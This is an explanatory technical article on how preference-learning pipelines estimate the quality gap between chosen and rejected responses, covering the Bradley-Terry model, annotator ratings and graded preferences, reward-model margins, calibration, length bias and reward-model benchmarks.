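# Measuring the Quality Gap Between Chosen and Rejected Responses in Preference Learning

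## What a quality difference between two responses is

Preference learning trains language models on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label from a person or a judge model that marks one response as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). The label does not record how much better the chosen response is. The quality gap is how much better the chosen response actually is than the rejected one. Nobody observes this gap directly, so developers estimate it from ratings, from the scores of a separately trained model, or from the probabilities that language models assign to the two responses. Most published experiments on these estimates use open models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters and rely on model judges, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the largest systems.

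A language model spreads probability over all the responses it could give to a prompt. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference model is a frozen copy from the start of training, and developers compare the policy with it to measure how much training has changed the policy's probabilities. If the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a million and the policy gives it three in a million, the response's log-probability has risen by log 3, or about 1.1 (natural log).

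Developers use two main methods to train a policy from preference pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the common design as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. Developers then train the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from the reference model. The other method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, and uses the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's probability as the score.

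In their standard form, both routes use only the label. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate how this can favor the less valuable model. One model removes a critical medical error on a single prompt, while a rival improves spelling and style on two others. The rival wins two comparisons to one, even though their illustrative numbers value the medical fix at 100 and each cosmetic fix at 0.2. They also prove that no algorithm with only win-or-lose labels can pick the best available model for every possible set of preferences. This worst-case result doesn't show how much developers lose on ordinary data.

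Knowing the size of a gap also helps predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If annotators strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they would very likely prefer B to C, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025).

Developers use an estimated gap in four ways. They select pairs whose gap falls within some range. They order pairs, for instance from clear cases to close ones. They weight pairs so that some affect the policy more than others. They also set a target separation for each pair, wide for some and narrow for others. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes selection and re-weighting as established strategies, while *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) uses gaps as targets.

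### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from labels to gaps, developers need an assumption about how gaps produce labels. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate playing strengths, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y) and takes the probability of preferring one response to be the logistic function of the difference between two scores:

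P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The table gives the probabilities for some other score differences. Its last column shows the loss that training minimizes, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label.

| Score difference | Odds for the better response | Probability of preferring it | Loss, −log σ |
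|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The formula can also be inverted. If a share p of annotators picks the first response, the implied score difference is log(p / (1 − p)), so a share of 80% gives log 4, or about 1.39. When p is close to 0 or 1, a small change in p changes the implied difference a lot. Moving from 95% to 97% raises it from 2.94 to 3.48, as large an increase as moving from 50% to 63%.

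The logistic shape follows from a particular assumption about noise. In the general case of rankings, which Fang and colleagues describe, each item has a fixed utility plus an independent random disturbance from the Gumbel distribution, and the sum determines its rank. With two items, the difference between the disturbances follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula as a special case of a broader probabilistic model of quality, also under specific distributional assumptions. The numbers in the table therefore hold for annotators whose errors have this logistic form, and a different error distribution would turn the same shares into somewhat different gaps.

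### What the labels leave undetermined

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to a prompt 2 and 1. If we add 100 to both scores, the difference is still 1 and the predicted probability that the first response is preferred is still 0.73. We can add a different constant for every prompt without changing the prediction for any pair. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences, and also the same best policy when there is a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that the zero level of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 4 does not show that a response is good, and a higher score on one prompt than on another need not mean anything. The difference between the scores of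 two responses to the same prompt is unaffected, because the constant cancels.

The unit of that difference is also a convention. In one of their simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues divide the true difference in utility by a "choice temperature" before applying the logistic function, so a higher temperature makes the simulated annotator more erratic. With a true difference of 0.2, the annotator picks the better option 73% of the time at their chosen temperature of 0.2, but only 55% of the time at a temperature of 1. A difference of 1 at temperature 1 gives the same label probabilities as a difference of 2 at temperature 2, so no number of labels can distinguish the two cases. The standard formula fixes the temperature at 1, which makes annotator noise the unit of measurement.

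Careful and hurried annotators can agree entirely about what is good and still produce different fitted gaps for the same pair. If annotators are more erratic on hard mathematics than on small talk, the fitted gaps in mathematics shrink even though the differences in quality do not.

A single label gives only the sign of the gap. If seven of ten annotators pick the first response, the implied difference is log(7/3), about 0.85, but the standard error is about 0.69, so even ten labels measure the gap poorly. With one annotator there is no share to convert into a difference, and Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses.

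Taken literally, the one label is misleading about the size of the difference, because it amounts to a unanimous vote. As the last column of the table shows, the loss falls from 0.049 at a difference of 3 to 0.002 at a difference of 6, and it keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference fits best. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, stress that unanimity need not reflect the truth. If 80% of people would prefer a response, three annotators drawn at random will all pick it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the best-fitting difference is then infinite, although the real one is 1.39. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* observes that a marginal preference calls for a target probability well below 1. With a target of 0.73 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a difference of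 1.

In practice, reward models still return finite scores. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this largely to smoothness, meaning that similar responses receive similar scores. Because one network scores every response, it cannot widen each gap independently. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call this underfitting and consider it useful because it keeps the policy from optimizing for infinite rewards.

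Smoothness also means that a large set of labels over related pairs contains some information about the size of the gaps. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, where the true utilities are known, Bradley-Terry models fitted to choices alone recovered gap sizes better than chance, though less well than a method that also used response times. But the size of the fitted gaps depends on the network and its regularization as well as on the responses.

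All of this assumes that a hidden score exists. Under Bradley-Terry, score differences add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A beats C by 2 and is preferred to C with probability 0.88. People do not always choose that way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes cycles in preferences to different qualities dominating different comparisons. An annotator might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity. The differences A − B, B − C and C − A would then all have to be positive, but they must sum to zero, so no set of scores can fit.

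Disagreement between annotators can hide strong preferences. If half the annotators favour a response by 3 and the other half favour its rival by 3, the overall share is 50% and the implied gap is 0, the same as if every annotator were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot reveal such groups of annotators, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

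### Four quantities that share a name

Papers on preference data speak of "the gap" or "the margin" of a pair and may have any of four quantities in mind.

*Worth* is the quality gap itself, or how much it matters to somebody which of the two responses they get. *Label confidence* is the probability that the label identifies the better response. *Separation* is how well the current model already distinguishes the two responses, for instance by raising the chosen one's probability over the reference model's much more than the rejected one's. *Training value* is how much the policy improves from training on the pair. These quantities are often correlated, since a terrible response is usually easy to recognize, but they don't have to be. Much confusion about which pairs are "good" comes from treating a measurement of one as a measurement of another.

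Whitfill and Slocum use two comparisons to distinguish worth from label confidence. In one, the responses are identical except that the rejected one has an obvious spelling error. In the other, the rejected response contains dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everybody would choose correctly in both, so Bradley-Terry assigns both the same large gap, although one mistake is trivial and the other could hurt somebody. The model measures how reliably people choose, which matches worth only where the two rise and fall together. This would be true even with unlimited annotators and perfect estimates.

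Label confidence and separation favored opposite answers in a pair that Huang and colleagues found in a public training set. The reward model that supplied the labels scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above a correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies 99.8% confidence in a false label. The language model to be trained separated the two answers by 5.5 points in favor of the correct one. Someone sorting pairs by the reward model's score gap would have kept this pair as an especially clear example.

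Separation is also a poor guide to training value. Two responses may differ greatly in worth, but if the policy already separates them well, it has little left to learn from the pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO update gives each pair a weight that shrinks as separation grows. The weight is 0.5 when the policy does not distinguish the responses and about 0.05 when it separates them by 3. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) got better policies from the pairs that their model ranked least accurately.

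### Two example pairs

Two invented pairs will serve to test each measure.

In pair A, the prompt asks how much medicine a 12 kg child needs at 15 mg per kilogram. The chosen response reads "Multiply the dose by the weight: 15 × 12 = 180 mg." The rejected response is the same sentence with 480 in place of 180. The texts differ by one character, but the quality gap is large because a parent who followed the rejected response would give nearly three times the right dose.

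Label confidence in pair A depends on the annotator. One who does the multiplication will almost never get the label wrong, while one who skims for tone and clarity can only guess. Separation depends on a single number in the text, because any language model assigns both responses the same probability up to that number. The training value depends on whether the policy can already multiply 15 by 12.

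In pair B, the prompt asks why the sky is blue. The chosen response has about 120 words, with a friendly opening and four bullet points. The rejected one explains the scattering of sunlight in two plain sentences. Both are correct and answer the question. The label exists because the annotator had to pick one, and another annotator might well pick the other. The two texts share almost no phrases, but the quality gap between them is close to zero.

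Real data contain similar pairs. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The recorded value was 0.13 for two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of them more formal and informative, and 6.34 for a pair in which the rejected response to a question about data structures was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?".

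Pair B can still affect training even though its quality gap is near zero. The responses differ in a hundred or more words, so a policy that tends to write bullet points may assign them very different probabilities. If many pairs in a dataset happen to have the long bulleted response labelled as chosen, training will push the policy towards long bulleted answers, whether or not they are more helpful.

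## Ratings and stated strength of preference

The most direct way to estimate a quality gap is to ask the annotator, who may be a person or a model judge, how large it is. Some developers collect a separate rating for each response and subtract one from the other. Others show the annotator both responses together and ask whether one is slightly better or much better.

### Subtracting one rating from another

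The rating gap is the chosen response's rating minus the rejected response's rating. Much of the published work computes it from the ratings in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses from a range of language models. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 on criteria such as helpfulness and whether it followed the instructions, according to *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*. That paper gives the example of a request for an acrostic poem on "ABC". The chosen response is a finished poem rated 10. If the rejected response abandons the letters after the first line and breaks off mid-word, it is rated 1 and the gap is 9. If the rejected response is three terse lines that follow the letters, it is rated 7 and the gap is 3.

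Ratings can also come from crowds. For SHP, a dataset of replies to Reddit posts, *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* scores each reply by its net positive votes, which also depend on how many people saw the reply.

Rating gaps are often small. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) plot the gaps for 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and 7,000 pairs from Argilla, a maker of data-labelling tools. About half of the pairs in each set differ by less than 1.0, and 7,387 of the UltraFeedback pairs (about 12%) differ by less than 0.5.

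Gaps of this size are hard to tell apart from noise. The response with the higher rating becomes the chosen one, so the gap is never negative and random rating errors don't cancel out across pairs. Suppose two responses are equally good and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The expected gap is then 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. If s is half a point, a dataset with no quality differences would have an average gap of about 0.56.

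Coarse scales hide some small gaps and exaggerate others. On a scale of whole numbers, responses that deserve 3.4 and 2.6 both get a 3, so a real difference of 0.8 disappears. Responses that deserve 3.6 and 3.4 get a 4 and a 3, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 1.

Annotators for the dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) first rated each response and then compared the two, so their answers can show how often a five-point scale misses a preference. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Conversely, 7.4% of samples had no overall preference even though the ratings differed by a point or more, probably because annotators' opposing preferences cancelled out.

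Averaging over several criteria shrinks any gap that lies in only one of them. The same annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If two responses get 5 and 1 for correctness and tie on everything else, the average gap is 0.8. If one response is instead a point ahead on all five criteria, the average gap is 1, even though part of that lead may come from being longer and more complex.

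### Stating the strength of a preference

Annotators can also grade how much better one response is than the other, which avoids subtracting one rating from another. Meta collected such judgments for its Llama 2 models in 2023 and used them as margins when it trained reward models (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*). For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues offered six grades, which are −1 (slightly better), −2 (better) and −3 (much better) for the first response, and 1, 2 and 3 for the second. Following Llama 2's example, they left out zero to force a choice, so that annotators would look harder at small differences. A separate option covers cases in which neither response is valid.

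Three to five people judged most pairs. To get one score per pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three labels closest to one another and rounded to a whole number. They dropped pairs whose three labels spanned more than 2 points, which removed 10% of the tasks. They also dropped the 22% of samples whose final score was zero. Labels of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to −0.33 and round to zero.

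Under these rules, a pair receives a final strength of 1, 2 or 3 only if its retained annotators agree about which response is better. Since the scale has no zero, labels with opposite signs can lie within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Any mixture of the two averages to something close to zero, and the pair drops out. Averaging can therefore produce a tie even though individual annotators could not declare one.

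The preference grades are numeric codes for verbal labels, and the procedure doesn't establish that "much better" is three times as large a preference as "slightly better". The grades do have a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' separate helpfulness ratings. Among slight preferences, 58.0% go with a difference of one point, while 93.4% of strong preferences go with a difference of 3 or 4. But annotators gave both judgments in the same task, so some may have picked the grade to match the ratings they had just given.

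Groups of annotators also differ in how often they use the strong grades. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a successor dataset by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), has over 40,000 pairs rated on the same scale. Its judgments on general, science and programming prompts cluster near −2 and 2, while those on non-English prompts cluster near 0. *HelpSteer3-Preference* offers two possible reasons: the annotators came from different vendors, who may have trained them differently, and the non-English prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of early ChatGPT conversations.

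Neither reason alone explains the difference. Scale AI, the vendor for the first three groups, also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where judgments cluster near 0. The programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet judgments on them cluster near −2 and 2. Whatever the cause, a 2 from one group may represent a different quality gap than a 2 from another, and a developer who pools the data treats the two as equal.

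### Do raters agree on strength?

Raters agree fairly well on which response is better. In a 300-prompt test for *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and model annotators did so more than 90% of the time. Such figures depend heavily on whether close calls are counted. *Style Over Substance* (2023) points out that one well-known estimate of agreement between model judges and crowd workers falls from about 80% to about 60% when ties and inconsistent labels are included.

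Wang and colleagues measured agreement on direction and strength together by computing a weighted kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The weighted version penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a disagreement between −3 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and 1. The raw labels had a kappa of 0.489, which Wang and colleagues call moderate. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping the zeros raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference has a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering.

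The filtered figures are weak evidence that annotators agree on strength. Suppose two annotators always agreed on which response was better but chose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" at random. If they used all six grades equally often, their weighted kappa would be 0.77 with −1 and 1 treated as neighboring grades, or 0.86 with them treated as 2 points apart. The final filter guarantees agreement on which response is better, so that agreement alone could account for most of the 0.878. The raw 0.489 better reflects how people judge before filtering removes their disagreements.

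In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether strong preferences in HelpSteer3 are easier to reproduce than slight ones. They hid one annotator's vote at a time, kept the cases in which the remaining annotators agreed on direction, and averaged the strength of their votes. The hidden vote went the same way 96.35% of the time when the average was 1.5 or lower, and every time when it was higher. They caution that this does not show that the grades are equally spaced or that they can serve as probabilities.

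The result is weaker still because HelpSteer3 excluded pairs whose three retained labels span more than 2 points. This rules out a pair with labels of 2, 2 and −1, for example, and means that a hidden vote can go against the other two only if both are "slightly better". The exclusion rule therefore guarantees perfect agreement at higher strengths, however erratic the annotators were.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides cleaner but very limited evidence. Ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and in 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". These percentages imply 46 and 29 comparisons, so the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points and could be due to chance. The remaining cases were not all reversals, because participants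 could also answer "about the same".

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares a model judge's score differences with human votes on dialogues about dementia care. The human raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The judge's score differences had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the direction of the human votes, which the paper takes as a sign that the judge captures how strong a preference is. I don't think this is enough evidence, because a judge that got most directions right but chose the sizes of the differences arbitrarily would also produce a positive correlation.

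### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues argue that numerical scales are the problem, because annotators who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores. Their alternative is to compare comparisons. An annotator looks at two preference pairs, which may have different prompts, and says which shows the stronger preference. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

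r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

where r is the hidden score from the Bradley-Terry model. The weaker pair's margin thus becomes a lower bound for the stronger pair's margin. If the model being trained currently puts C ahead of D by 1.5, the loss pushes it to put A ahead of B by at least 1.5. The bound moves as the model's own estimate changes, and Chittepu and colleagues keep it between 0 and 10 to stabilize training. They call the version for DPO DPO-PoP, short for "preference over preference". They ground the idea in MACBETH, a decision-analysis method from 1994 that builds a numerical scale out of qualitative judgments of how much more attractive one option is than another.

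Annotators who compare two pairs by strength of preference don't need a shared understanding of "much better". A strict annotator and a generous one can grade every pair differently and still agree on which preference is stronger. The comparison can also distinguish pairs that would get the same grade, whether that is "slightly better" or the highest grade on the scale.

This method requires more reading and gives less information per answer. An annotator may have to read two prompts and four responses for a single binary judgment. The number of possible comparisons also grows with the square of the number of pairs. For 60,000 pairs there are about 1.8 billion, of which Chittepu and colleagues use 120,000. They discard ties in their experiment with a model annotator, so the closest cases are excluded here as well.

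The answers also put the gaps in order without determining their size. If three pairs with no responses in common had gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3, an annotator would rank them exactly as if the gaps were 0.2, 1 and 30. Chittepu and colleagues consider it an advantage to infer continuous margins instead of a few discrete grades, but the annotator supplies only the order, and the numerical values come from the model's current scores.

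In most of their experiments, Chittepu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's ratings to decide which of two pairs showed the stronger preference, choosing the one with the larger rating gap. In another, GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs drawn from a sample of 5,000. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the answers derived from ratings, its margins had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the rating gaps, compared with 0.30 for ordinary DPO, so it still recovered only a modest part of the ordering. Flipping answers at random lowered the correlation, while flips concentrated on nearly equal gaps did little harm to accuracy or win rates. The experiments did not test whether people find the task easier than using a rating scale, because no human annotators took part.

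### Scoring the example pairs

The scores in the table are invented but plausible. In pair A, one response gets a single digit wrong and gives a dose of 480 mg instead of 180 mg. In pair B, both responses correctly explain why the sky is blue.

| Measure | Pair A, judge does the multiplication | Pair A, judge overlooks the digit | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings out of 10 | 10 and 2 | 9 and 9 | 8 and 7 |
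| Rating gap | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Forced graded comparison | much better (3) | slightly better, in either direction (1 or −1) | slightly better (1) |

The two responses in pair A, the dangerous pair, differ only by a digit. A judge that overlooks the digit reports no gap, so a developer who sorts by its ratings would put pair A below pair B, the trivial one. Asking the judge which preference is stronger doesn't help, because it would name pair B, and pair A's margin would become the lower bound for pair B's margin.

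With forced choices, three annotators who all overlook the digit have to guess, and all three agree a quarter of the time. Under the HelpSteer2 rules, the pair has a one-in-eight chance of entering the dataset with the correct dose preferred, the same chance of entering with the wrong dose preferred, and a three-in-four chance of being excluded.

One careful annotator may not be enough to keep the pair in the training data. Suppose four people rate it 3, 1, −1 and −1, where positive numbers favor the correct dose and only the first person did the multiplication. The three closest ratings are 1, −1 and −1, so the procedure discards the 3 as an outlier. The remaining ratings average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the procedure drops the pair.

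## Differences in reward-model scores

A reward model can score pairs that no annotator has rated, so developers can use it to estimate the gap for every pair in a large dataset. The reward-model margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

m = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

Unlike a rating gap, the margin can be negative, which means that the reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The margin is never negative if the developer uses the same reward model to assign the labels, because the higher-scoring response always becomes the chosen one.

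### How win-or-lose labels produce magnitudes

In terms of the margin, the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

Zhao describes minimizing this loss as logistic regression on score differences. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as 3.05 for a margin of −3 and 6.00 for a margin of −6. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that maximizing the average probability of the labels, without the logarithm, would be a different objective. The loss on any pair would then be at most 1, so a model would be penalized little for being extremely wrong on a few pairs.

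The reward model learns how far apart to score two responses from how often annotators prefer each kind of response across similar pairs, even though each label records only a win or a loss. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of responses that differ only in whether they include an example, and they prefer the one with the example 80 times. A model that recognizes examples will give every response that has one roughly the same bonus. Each pair pushes that bonus up or down with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. At a bonus of 1.39, the model predicts that the response with the example wins 80% of the time. The 80 wins then push the bonus up by 0.2 each, and the 20 losses push it down by 0.8 each. Each side totals 16, so the bonus stops changing.

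The model can also combine preferences it learned separately. If responses with correct units win 90% of otherwise equal comparisons, the model adds 2.20 to the score for correct units. If these bonuses add up, a response with both advantages would get a margin of about 3.58, even if no training pair had that combination.

This generalization depends on what the model can recognize. A reward model that cannot multiply 15 by 12 will score the two doses in pair A with a margin close to zero, however many pairs about medicine it was trained on.

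A reward model's accuracy also depends on whether its training comparisons are related to the pair being scored. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tests this with a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The layer was trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets and then scored UltraFeedback pairs. Accuracy depended on the size of the learned margins and on "connectivity", a measure of how well the training comparisons link to the test data. SHP had the highest connectivity, but training on UltraFeedback gave the best accuracy because its margins were much larger. Four datasets are too few to separate the two influences precisely.

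### Calibration

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the reward model has learned the right scores, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the size of the margin. Researchers can test this by grouping held-out pairs by margin and counting how often annotators agree with the reward model. For example, they should agree on about 73% of pairs with a margin near 1. The reward model is calibrated if agreement matches the formula, overconfident if agreement is lower, and underconfident if it is higher.

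In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic found that reward models trained only on judgments of helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. According to Yang and colleagues, the match with the logistic curve held roughly for models from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ parameters.

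Anthropic's researchers limited this conclusion to data like the training set and to the range of scores they tested. Calibration got worse at higher scores, and accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored well. They gave three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and their scores lie closer together. As policies improve, more of the pairs that developers need to measure will consist of two high-scoring responses.

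In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) later tested many more reward models. They examined the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which one of four responses is correct. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities of being the correct response and compared these with how often the responses were correct. (Their appendix divides each score by the sum of the four, which fits the Bradley-Terry model only if "score" means the exponential of the raw output.) Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two, a small error, such as the one in Pair A, can make the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence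 is a less reliable guide to correctness.

A model can be calibrated without being informative. One that gave all four responses a probability of 25% would have no calibration error on this test, but all its margins would be zero. Huang and colleagues found a mislabelled answer with a margin of 6.2, but a single mistake like this doesn't disprove calibration, because the formula allows a few errors even at margins that large.

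### Comparing margins from two reward models

A margin of 2 from one reward model may represent a smaller quality gap than a margin of 1 from another, because regularization differs between models and annotator noise, which sets the unit of the margin, differs between training sets. In the experiment with four datasets, reward models with the same design, trained on the same number of pairs, produced margins of quite different sizes on the same test data.

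The way developers build the training pairs can also change the scale. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses pairs in which the chosen response is the best of N samples. The learned margin between two given responses grows linearly with N, and it grows faster when more of the sampled responses fall between them in quality. If the rejected response is a separate random sample, the fitted margin between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles of quality is (N − 1) × log(0.9 / 0.5). The margin between the same two responses is therefore 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8.

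Normalization puts scores from different models into a common range. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) subtract a model's lowest score in the dataset from each of its scores, then divide by the difference between its highest and lowest scores. If a model's scores run from −10 to 10, a margin of 2 becomes 0.1. However, one extreme score can change every normalized margin. If a single garbled response gets −30, the range doubles and the same margin becomes 0.05. The range also includes score differences between prompts, even though each prompt's zero level is arbitrary. Two models can therefore have the same normalized margin for a pair but very different chances of ranking the pair correctly.

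Converting margins into probabilities avoids this problem but requires labelled pairs. *WildReward* (2026) does this for a reward model with a different training loss by fitting two constants, a and b, in σ(a × margin + b). The resulting probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3% on average. The usual Bradley-Terry formula, σ(margin), did not suit the raw margins. It gives 55% at a margin of 0.2 and reaches 87% only at 1.9, but accuracy was 87% on the half of the pairs with margins above 0.2. The fitted constants may not suit another kind of data, and even a correct probability measures only confidence in the label.

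### Length, style and the source of a response

Annotators often prefer longer responses, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report that preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data are slightly longer, averaging 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 75.7 for rejected ones. Training can greatly enlarge such a bias. The models they trained with DPO, which uses no separate reward model, wrote responses about twice as long on average as those in the data.

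Their correction subtracts a fixed penalty for each token, replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) − α × length. They apply it within DPO, but it also works on reward-model scores. With α = 0.01, one of the values they used, 100 extra tokens lower the score by one point. If the long bulleted response in pair B has 120 more tokens than the short one and a raw margin of 1.5, the corrected margin is 0.3, which is closer to the true gap of about zero. The correction does not change the margin in pair A because both responses have the same length.

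A fixed length penalty applies equally to every extra token, so it also lowers the score of a proof or a set of instructions that needs to be long. It does not remove the points that reward models give for bullet lists or a friendly tone. Some reward models instead undervalue longer answers. Luo and colleagues describe cases in which reward models scored a short answer above a more thorough one that a model judge preferred, and a length penalty would widen those margins. The judge may have been biased toward detail, though, so it is uncertain how many of these cases are reward-model errors.

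Reward models can also favor responses from particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) compares win rates computed from reward-model scores with win rates implied by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Some models did better under the reward model than their human votes would predict. Recalibrating the reward model reduced the mismatch, even for models not used in the recalibration. But a win rate is an average over many prompts, so it can match human votes even if the reward model's margins are too large on some prompts and too small on others.

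### Unfamiliar prompts and preferences

Anthropic's researchers found a few pairs on which their reward models were confidently wrong. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One response said only that the assistant didn't know and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation with subtle errors, and the reward models scored it much higher. The researchers suggest the models may have failed because people wrote both responses, while the training data contained only text from language models.

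The same response can also be good for one user and bad for another. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to this, using a benchmark of 1,097 cases. Each case has four responses to the same task in different styles, along with prompts tailored to each style, so each response is the right choice for only one style of prompt. For a question about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition is paired with a terse, formal response, while a request for a talk to teenagers is paired with a casual, detailed one.

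Under this design, a reward model that gave higher scores to the same kind of response for every prompt would get 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 69.97% and 49.16%. A much larger language model, prompted to rank the responses, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%. Picking the best response requires three correct comparisons. If errors were independent, 69.97% accuracy on each would give a success rate of about 34%, which is below the observed 49.16%, so the errors tend to occur in the same cases.

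Margins also changed when only the prompt's wording changed. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways with the same meaning. The Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings in 57.95% of cases. In the other 42%, at least one margin changed sign or became zero. The large prompted model gave a consistent ranking in only 16.34% of cases. However, consistency alone does not show that a model judges responses well, because a model that ignored the prompt would always be consistent.

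These benchmarks help developers find a reward model that suits their prompts. They test only whether the sign of the margin is right, so a model could pass even if all its margins were far too large. Language models wrote both the responses and the tailored prompts in RMGAP, and human reviewers checked only a 20% sample. Zhou and Li did not test whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark lead to better policies.

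### Reward models that disagree

Two reward models with similar overall accuracy can misrank different response pairs. An ordinary benchmark may contain few of the pairs on which they differ, so Luo and colleagues searched for such pairs. They collected responses to 1,000 prompts from a pool of 20 language models and scored them with ten reward models. For every two reward models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the models' normalized margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better in each of the resulting 450 pairs. On a sample of 200 pairs, its judgments matched the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

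The reward models' agreement with the judge ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%. These rates cover only each model's most extreme disputes, in which two reward models favor opposite responses. Exactly one of the two agrees with the judge in each dispute, so the average over such disputes has to be 50%. The ten reported rates average 49.9%. The model with the 24.9% rate disagreed with the judge in about three quarters of its most extreme disputes, but it may still be right on most pairs.

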